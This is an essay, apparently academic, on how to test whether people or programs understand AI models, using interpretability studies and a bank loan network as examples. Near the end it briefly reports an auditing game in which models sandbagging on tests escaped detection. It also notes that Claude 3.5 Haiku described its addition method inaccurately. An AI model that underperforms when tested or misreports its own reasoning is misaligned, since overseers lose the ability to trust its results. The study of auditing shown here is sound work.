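Queloz and Beckmann (2026), in *A Polyphonic Conception of AI Understanding*, argue that a good test score is weaker evidence of understanding in a language model than in a person. In one of their examples, a version of GPT-2 reliably classified film reviews as positive or negative, but it relied partly on actors' names, and replacing a name often reversed its answer.

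People's abilities also tend to go together, so if an engineer explains a procedure well, we can usually expect her to be able to carry it out. In a language model, different mechanisms may produce the explanation and carry out the procedure. When Claude 3.5 Haiku added 36 and 59, one pathway estimated that the answer was near 92, and another computed the last digit, 5. But when asked how it had reached 95, Claude instead described the school method of adding the ones and carrying.

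In another case, GPT-4o correctly explained an ABAB rhyme scheme, then wrote a poem in which "soft" was supposed to rhyme with "out". When asked, it correctly said that the two words don't rhyme. Mancoridis and colleagues, who reported this, call it Potemkin understanding, after the fake villages Grigory Potemkin is said to have built to impress Catherine the Great. Queloz and Beckmann think the label goes too far, since GPT-4o could explain the scheme and recognise the mistake. We can't tell from its behaviour alone whether the right mechanism for writing the poem was missing, inactive, misapplied or overridden by other mechanisms.

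They call language models polyphonic because many mechanisms of varying quality contribute to each output. On their account, a model understands what it is doing in a given case if its output comes from "sound circuitry", meaning internal structure that matches the subject closely enough to give reliable answers. The model must contain this circuitry, the case must activate it in the right way, and it must control the output. The circuitry can differ from case to case, and it may consist of several rough methods that are reliable only together, as when Claude adds numbers.

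This standard excludes lucky shortcuts and probably Block's machine, whose stored answers need not share any structure with the subject. But it is hard to apply to an auditing program, because we would have to interpret the program to find out whether it understands the model it is auditing. If we used another program for that, we would then have to find out whether that program understands the first one.

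The bank can avoid this regress by checking the auditing program's claims directly. If the program reports that a certain hidden unit responds to listed postcodes, an engineer can force the unit on and see whether the network refuses an applicant it would otherwise accept. If it does, that is good evidence for the claim, whether or not the program understands anything. But it isn't a strong reason to trust the next claim, and checking every claim may take more time than the bank has.

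### Is a machine's success ours?

Arguably, we understand a model if our programs do. Scientists already depend on work they can't repeat themselves. *Why and How to Do Science When AI Is Better at It* (2026) holds that no single individual possesses scientific understanding. Kuorikoski and Ylikoski likewise attribute understanding to a scientist and her tools together. If a bank's engineers can understand its network as a team, although each knows only part of it, excluding a team member because it is a program seems arbitrary.

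Having access to someone or something that understands a subject doesn't give a person much understanding of it. Wilkenfeld says that people who know only which button to press for a prediction, or whom to ask, hardly understand the subject. Engineers on a team can each question part of the others' work, but an engineer who forwards a program's report may be unable to question any of the program's work.

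This matters most when we want to understand a model in order to oversee it. *Why and How to Do Science When AI Is Better at It* argues that a check on AI systems must not depend entirely on the systems being checked, and that it needs people who understand until we can confirm the systems' reliability independently. If the auditing program has the same fault as the model it audits, and no person understands either one, nobody can notice the fault. A bank that only wants its network to make fewer mistakes has less need for its staff to understand how a program found those mistakes, if it can test the corrected network.

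People can understand a program's results without repeating all of its work. Wilkenfeld gives the example of the astronomer Saul Perlmutter, who understands a type of supernova largely because he remembers the results of calculations he couldn't reproduce unaided. According to Wilkenfeld, scientists who rely on computers typically know what kind of result to expect, know the theory well enough to get a precise result from the computer, and can use the result afterwards. An engineer could meet similar conditions with an auditing program. If it reported that the network had begun to rely on income, she should be able to say which applicants this would affect and how to check the finding.

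A test could show whether the program has given her this kind of understanding. In *On scientific understanding with artificial intelligence*, Krenn, Pollice and colleagues (2022) suggest that an AI understands a theory if it can teach the theory to a human student so well that a referee can't distinguish the quality of the student's explanations from that of the AI's. Barman and colleagues object that a good teacher could fail because of a poor student, and that a teacher and student who were equally wrong could pass. They would test the student before and after the lessons, with different questions on the same material, and test the teacher separately.

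In the bank's case, the engineer would answer questions about the network, work with the auditing program, and then answer new questions without its help. If the program scores well and her answers don't improve, the program may understand the network, but she has learned little from using it.

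## Do the tests agree, and is one standard needed?

The bank can test its three explanations in several ways, and each suits a different view of understanding. In the table, we assume that a reader of explanation B can consult the list of postcodes.

| Test | A: low incomes | B: listed postcodes | C: every weight | View it serves |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Predict the decisions on the 100 applicants in the file | 95 right | 100 right | 100 right with a computer, no help without one | Knowing a correct explanation |
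| Switch everyone's income, keep the postcodes, and predict again | 5 right | 100 right | The same | Knowing a correct explanation, and ability |
| Foresee roughly what a recession would do to refusals | Wrong | Right | No help without a computer | De Regt's account |
| Find the fault, which is that the network relies on postcodes | Blames the wrong feature | States the fault | The reader can't see it | Ability |
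| Repair the network so that it accepts people from one listed postcode | No help | Says which decisions to correct, but not which weights to change | Lists the weights, but not which ones to change | Ability |
| Say how the network recognises a listed postcode | No | No | Contains the answer, but the reader can't see it | Knowing the mechanism |

Explanation B does at least as well as A on every test, so the tests never disagree about which of the two is better. But the gap between them is much larger on some tests than on others. On the bank's own file, it is 5 predictions in 100. After the switch, it is 95, because A is then right only about the five people who used to be exceptions.

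C is harder to rank. An engineer with a computer can use it to rerun the network on any application and try out any change, but without a computer she would do better with A, which at least gets 95 decisions right.

Suppose the network does arithmetic on the digits, and someone correctly describes that arithmetic. An engineer who wants to remove one postcode would prefer this description to B, because she can use it to find the calculation to change. An applicant who wonders about her sister's street would prefer B, because she can look the street up. The bank could publish both, but any test that ranks one above the other would match only one of these readers' preferences.

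### Fidelity and usefulness to people

Several studies have examined whether the explanations with the best fidelity scores also help people most. An early one, *What I Cannot Predict, I Do Not Understand* (Colin, Fel and colleagues, 2021), used 1,150 participants to test six attribution methods on image classifiers. In each of three rounds, participants saw five images with the classifier's answers and heatmaps, then predicted its answers for seven new images without heatmaps. One comparison group never saw heatmaps, and another saw heatmaps unrelated to the classifier.

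The three classifiers had different tasks. The first told huskies from wolves by the image background. The second sorted leaves from two plant families that non-experts find hard to tell apart. The third had to tell kit foxes from red foxes, and it misclassified half the images that participants saw.

In the husky and wolf task, people who had seen Grad-CAM maps were right in 84.1% of their predictions in the last session, compared with 62.9% for people who had seen no maps. Plain gradient maps were among the least useful in this task but among the most useful in the task with leaves. No method helped in the task with foxes.

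Colin and colleagues then measured fidelity by deleting the pixels each method ranked highest and recording how far the classifier's score fell. Methods with better fidelity scores were not more useful to people. If anything, the relationship was slightly negative, and some of the least useful methods had among the best fidelity scores.

They suggest that heatmaps failed with foxes because a heatmap shows where to look but not what to look for. If an ear is highlighted, we can't tell whether the classifier is responding to how pointed it is or how narrow. In support of this, they found that heatmaps helped less when the highlighted regions of the two classes looked more alike.

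The evidence about fidelity is thin, because it comes from six methods and only two tasks in which any of them helped. The methods' maps also differed in appearance and complexity, not just fidelity, so Baer, Zhang and colleagues (2026) varied fidelity alone in *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?*. They drew irregular curves and hid a peak or a valley in each. A simulated AI classified the curves by this feature, and a heatmap marked its location. The researchers shifted the heatmap sideways to control how much of it covered the peak or valley.

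They assigned 200 people to four levels of overlap. Each person practised on 20 curves with feedback, predicted the AI's answers for 20 more, and then described the pattern they thought it used. Guessing would be right 50% of the time.

| Overlap with the right place | Correct predictions | People who named the right pattern |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 69.0% | 14 of 51 |
| 85% | 62.5% | 17 of 51 |
| 70% | 54.4% | 4 of 50 |
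| 55% | 52.5% | 2 of 48 |

So fidelity matters when everything else stays the same. The comparison between 100% and 85% fidelity was inconclusive, since the data fit anything from a fall of 14.8 percentage points to a rise of 1.7. Below 70% there was no further meaningful fall, perhaps because people were already doing little better than guessing.

Even among people given a perfect heatmap, some predicted very well and others did no better than chance. Baer and colleagues also found people who predicted accurately but named the wrong pattern. Two tests of the same person's understanding therefore gave different results, although some may have noticed the right pattern without being able to describe it.

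In *Rethinking XAI Evaluation*, Oliveira e Silva, Jesus and colleagues (2026) studied people more like the bank's staff. The 37 participants, including professional fraud analysts, completed 3,735 reviews of financial and medical risk cases. They reviewed each case with a model's score and one of eight kinds of Shapley value, or with no explanation. The kinds differ in what they substitute for a missing feature.

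None of the eight explanation methods reliably made participants' decisions more accurate, but several made participants more confident. The fidelity measures did not predict which explanations people would find clear. One kind of Shapley value did best when the researchers removed features in order of importance, and another did best when they put features back, but participants were unusually likely to call both confusing.

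This study measured whether people judged the cases correctly, not whether they could predict what the model would do. An analyst might see exactly why the model flagged a payment and still be no better at telling whether it was fraudulent. The result is therefore evidence against the view that explanations improve decisions, but it is weaker evidence about whether the analysts understood the model.

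Ratings are also a doubtful standard for judging other tests. *Do Metrics for Counterfactual Explanations Align with User Perception?* (2026) reports that automatic measures agree only weakly with people's ratings, even when combined. The ratings may be partly at fault, since Shymanski, Brue and Sen argue in *Not All Explanations are Created Equal* (2025) that most explanations, correct or not, make users more satisfied. In the experiment with curves, people's ratings were related to their accuracy only when the heatmaps were fully correct.

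Some researchers are more optimistic. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) treats it as established that explanations with higher simulatability also get higher usefulness ratings, and uses a program's predictions to estimate how useful explanations would be to people. But in Hase and Bansal's 2020 experiment, ratings did not predict how much an explanation helped. Results for one fidelity measure also may not hold for another. *DocXEval* (2026), which compared explanation methods for models that read documents, found two fidelity measures that were unrelated to any of the others.

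### Finding a fact and changing it

Mechanists might expect that finding where a network stores something will show them where to change it. *Does Localization Inform Editing?* (Hase, Bansal and colleagues, 2023) tested this on 652 facts that the language model GPT-J completed correctly, using a method called causal tracing to find where the model holds each fact.

1. Give the model a prompt such as "The Space Needle is in the city of" and record its hidden states. In one example, the probability of "Seattle" was 0.923.
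2. Add random noise to the numbers that represent "The Space Needle". The probability fell to 0.001.
3. Repeat the noisy run, but copy in the hidden states that a few neighbouring layers had in the first run. The more the probability recovers, the more information about the fact those layers carry.

They then used an editing method, ROME, to change the weights in one layer so that the model would give a false answer. If tracing showed where to edit, edits should have worked best in layers where tracing had found the fact. But in layer 6, which ROME normally edits in GPT-J, the correlation between tracing results and edit success was −0.13, and in most layers it was close to zero. The choice of layer accounted for 94.7% of the variation in how well edits worked. Adding the tracing results raised this only to 94.8%.

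ROME worked so well that there were few failures for tracing to predict. Its average score was above 96% in every layer tried except the last. Hase and colleagues also tested other editing methods and other tasks, such as erasing a fact. In these, the choice of layer explained much less of the variation in results, yet tracing never explained more than about 3 additional percentage points. Tracing added the most in a task they had designed to resemble it, in which the model had to give the right answer despite the noise.

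"Does Localization Inform Editing?" suggests that a change in one layer can override what the model has gathered in others, so a fact may be in one place and still be easy to change from another. On this reading, tracing shows where the information is and editing shows where a change would be effective, so an engineer could know the first without knowing the second. The paper warns that its results may not apply to models much larger than GPT-J, which has 6 billion parameters.

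The same split appears in more recent work on the features found by tools such as sparse autoencoders. *Enhancing Automated Interpretability with Output-Centric Feature Descriptions* (2025) tests a feature's description in two ways. First, a language model reads the description and writes some texts that should activate the feature and some that should not. Second, researchers turn the feature up and check whether the description fits the change in the model's output.

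A description can pass a test of what activates a feature and fail a test of what the feature does. *Circuit Insights* (2025) describes a feature that responds to the word "on" and to certain verbs, but whose main effect is to make the model write phrases such as "based on" and "the basis of". According to *From Input to Output* (2026), the texts that activate a feature are an especially poor guide to its effects in a network's middle layers. *Evaluating Neuron Explanations* (2025) treats what activates a unit and what the unit does as different problems, which may need different tests.

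These disagreements are easier to accept than those in the studies of people. Both descriptions of the feature are true, so we can combine them. But a developer who has to pick one heatmap for her users can't combine a high fidelity score with a low usefulness score in the same way.

### Letting the question decide

Zednik (2019), in *Solving the Black Box Problem*, would expect tests to disagree. He holds that a model is opaque only to someone who lacks the knowledge they need for their purpose, not in itself. He sorts out what different people need by using four questions from David Marr's work on explanation in cognitive science.

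- What does the system do? The answer gives the output for each input.
- Why does it do that? The answer relates the inputs and outputs to things in the world and identifies the regularity that the system has picked up.
- How does it do it? The answer describes the steps in between.
- Where does it do it? The answer identifies the physical parts that carry out the steps.

Zednik's example is also a system that assesses loans. A clerk has to know what to enter, such as whether the year comes first in a date of birth. The employee who decides on the loan has to know that an output of 0.794 means a high risk. A refused applicant wants to know which facts about her counted, and a regulator wants to know whether the system has learned to treat a foreign birthplace as a risk. Engineers mostly ask how the system works and where in it each step happens, because they have to change it.

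By this standard, explanation B shows what the network does, but only part of why it does it. A full answer would also include what the postcodes stood for in the training data, such as a higher rate of missed repayments. None of the bank's three explanations covers this, though a regulator might care about it more than anything in the table.

Zednik illustrates how-questions with an experiment by Dieuwke Hupkes and colleagues on networks that read sums such as 5 − ((2 − 3) + 7) from left to right. A network could work out the inner brackets first, or it could keep a running total and flip the signs as needed. Both methods give −1, so the answer alone can't show which one a network uses. But just after reading the 3, a network using the first method should hold −1, and one using the second should hold 6. Hupkes's team trained small programs to read these values from the hidden states, and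 the results fitted the running total better.

In *Mechanistic versus Functional Understanding* (2019), Tania Lombrozo and Daniel Wilkenfeld draw a related distinction between understanding a thing through its parts and causes and understanding it through its function. They argue that these are at least understandings of different things. Someone may know what a unit in a network is for without knowing how it works, so a test of one may disagree with a test of the other. *Defining Explainable AI for Requirements Analysis* (2026) similarly argues that much of the dispute about whether neural networks are explainable arises because people expect different types of explanation.

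An explanation must answer a question that the person receiving it has reason to ask. Otherwise it would be too easy to excuse a bad explanation, since we can usually find some question that it answers. Explanation A may be good enough for an accountant's estimate, but that doesn't justify giving it to a refused applicant. The person asking also doesn't get to decide whether the answer is correct.

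A bigger problem is that people may not know what to ask. An applicant who believes explanation A will ask how much more she needs to earn. No income would be enough at her present address, but she will learn this only if the bank corrects her question instead of just answering it.

Knowing the question and the user also doesn't settle which explanation method to use. In Colin's experiments, similar groups of people all had the same task, predicting a classifier's answers, but the method that worked best for huskies and wolves was not the best for leaves. The bank can use Zednik's framework to work out what kind of answer an applicant needs, but it still has to test which explanation gives her that answer.

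### Looking for one notion behind the tests

Other researchers connect the tests more closely. Hong and Roth, following Yanda Chen and colleagues, regard simulatability as a special case of faithfulness in which the predictor must be a person or a language model. Mayne and colleagues measure faithfulness by how much an explanation improves predictions. They point out that LIME and SHAP (a popular method based on Shapley values) also select explanations by how well they predict the model's outputs.

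But an explanation can be faithful without helping a reader predict the model, or the reverse. Explanation C is completely faithful but doesn't help an unaided reader predict anything. The class name "surgeon" helped simulators predict a classifier's outputs without describing how it recognised surgeons. *Limitations of Automated Simulatability* therefore treats simulatability as a test of whether an explanation conveys its content to the user, which existing measures mostly leave out.

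The what-if question, which Kuorikoski and Ylikoski put at the centre of understanding, is a better candidate for the common notion. We can ask what the network would do given a new applicant, a changed income, a different hidden state or different weights. Fidelity tests check whether an explanation implies the right answers to some of these questions, while simulatability tests check whether a person can work out the answers. Mechanists ask mostly about hidden states, and engineers who repair a network ask about its weights.

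This way of relating the tests explains how they can disagree without any of them being faulty, but it doesn't give us a single score. Suppose an auditor asks 100 what-if questions, 90 about applicants like those in the file and 10 about applicants with switched incomes. Someone who relies on explanation A will get about 86 right. If the auditor reverses the proportions, the same person will get about 14 right. Her reason for choosing one mixture over the other has to come from what she wants to do with the answers. So even someone who accepts a single notion of understanding needs something like Zednik's questions to turn it into a test.

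### Doing without understanding

Maya Krishnan doubts that we need to settle on a standard. In *Against Interpretability* (2020), she argues that "interpretability" has no precise meaning for algorithms, and that people who ask for it usually want something else, such as a justified decision or freedom from discrimination. They can often get that by other means. For example, without explaining any individual refusal, the bank could compare how often the network refuses people from different groups, and stop using it if the differences are unacceptable.

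Juan Durán and Nico Formanek make the related argument in *Grounds for Trust* (2018) that scientists can be justified in trusting a computer simulation that nobody could follow step by step, if they have good evidence that it is reliable. Such evidence includes checks against data, a record of success and expert judgement. Durán's later work applies the same idea to machine learning.

Some auditing evidence supports Krishnan, since the most successful tools in AuditBench found hidden behaviours without looking inside the models. A similar view holds that opacity is a problem only for developers. Zednik replies that many other people have to work with a system or live with its decisions. In his example, a regulator can't identify discrimination if she can't tell what the system has learned about birthplaces.

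Krishnan could reply that the regulator only has to change the birthplace on some applications and see whether the decisions change. That would often work, and the regulator would then know whether birthplace affects the decisions. On several philosophical accounts, she would also understand the system better, so to that extent the disagreement is about whether to call what she has learned understanding. Krishnan's argument is stronger when a purpose requires no knowledge of what the decisions depend on, as when the bank only wants to know how many of its loans will go unpaid.

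Reliability has limits too. Durán and Formanek could fairly say that testing the COVID-19 networks at new hospitals was a reliability check that exposed the problem. But the test showed only that the networks were failing. To fix them, a developer would also need to know why, which the researchers learned from the saliency maps and the swapped markers.

Test results are least informative about a model that behaves differently when tested. In Taylor's auditing game, investigators who saw only inputs and outputs could not identify the models that were sandbagging. This shows that we can't always rely on test results when we lack an explanation, though it doesn't show that looking inside the models would have worked.

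### Is the demand to understand confused?

A more radical response is that the rules people look for behind a network's answers don't exist. Demichelis's *What Is It That You Don't Understand?* (2024; in English, 2026) draws on Ludwig Wittgenstein to argue this. We learn words from examples of their use, not from rules. A rule for using the word "cat" would need another rule for applying it, and so on without end. Engineers turned to neural networks because they couldn't write down such rules, and they trained the networks on examples too. Demichelis concludes that it is "nonsensical" to seek the rule by which a network calls one thing a cat and another a dog.

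He compares the network to a linguist imagined by the philosopher W. V. O. Quine. Someone points to a rabbit and says "gavagai", and the linguist can't tell whether the word means the rabbit, its ears or its position. Similarly, if every training picture labeled "wolf" contains snow, the network may learn to apply the label to the snow.

Wittgenstein's regress is about what makes it correct to apply a word in a certain way. Someone who explains a network usually wants to know what its outputs depend on instead. The bank's network refuses people from listed postcodes by computing a function, which explanation B describes, and it doesn't have to interpret a rule to do this. With the wolves, we can show the network a wolf on grass and an empty field of snow, and see which it calls a wolf. A few pictures won't rule out every other hypothesis, but scientists face that difficulty with everything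 they study.

Demichelis is more persuasive about how much an explanation can cover. There may be no short rule that captures everything a network calls a cat, just as there is none for what people call a cat. His standard for "explainability" is also very strict. It requires the complete absence of ambiguity that he associates with mathematics, and few philosophers who discuss explanation ask for that. His practical advice is quite moderate. He says developers should offer partial interpretations, look at the training data, and consider who profits from a system. He thinks failing to make this effort would be unacceptable in a liberal society, given how often such systems discriminate against people.

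He also claims that understanding can't be formalised, and that the only evidence of it is people's own sense of having understood. If he is right, most of the tests in the table are pointless. But his claim fits badly with the results when people studied the curves, because with less accurate heatmaps, their opinion of the explanations didn't indicate how well they could predict the AI.
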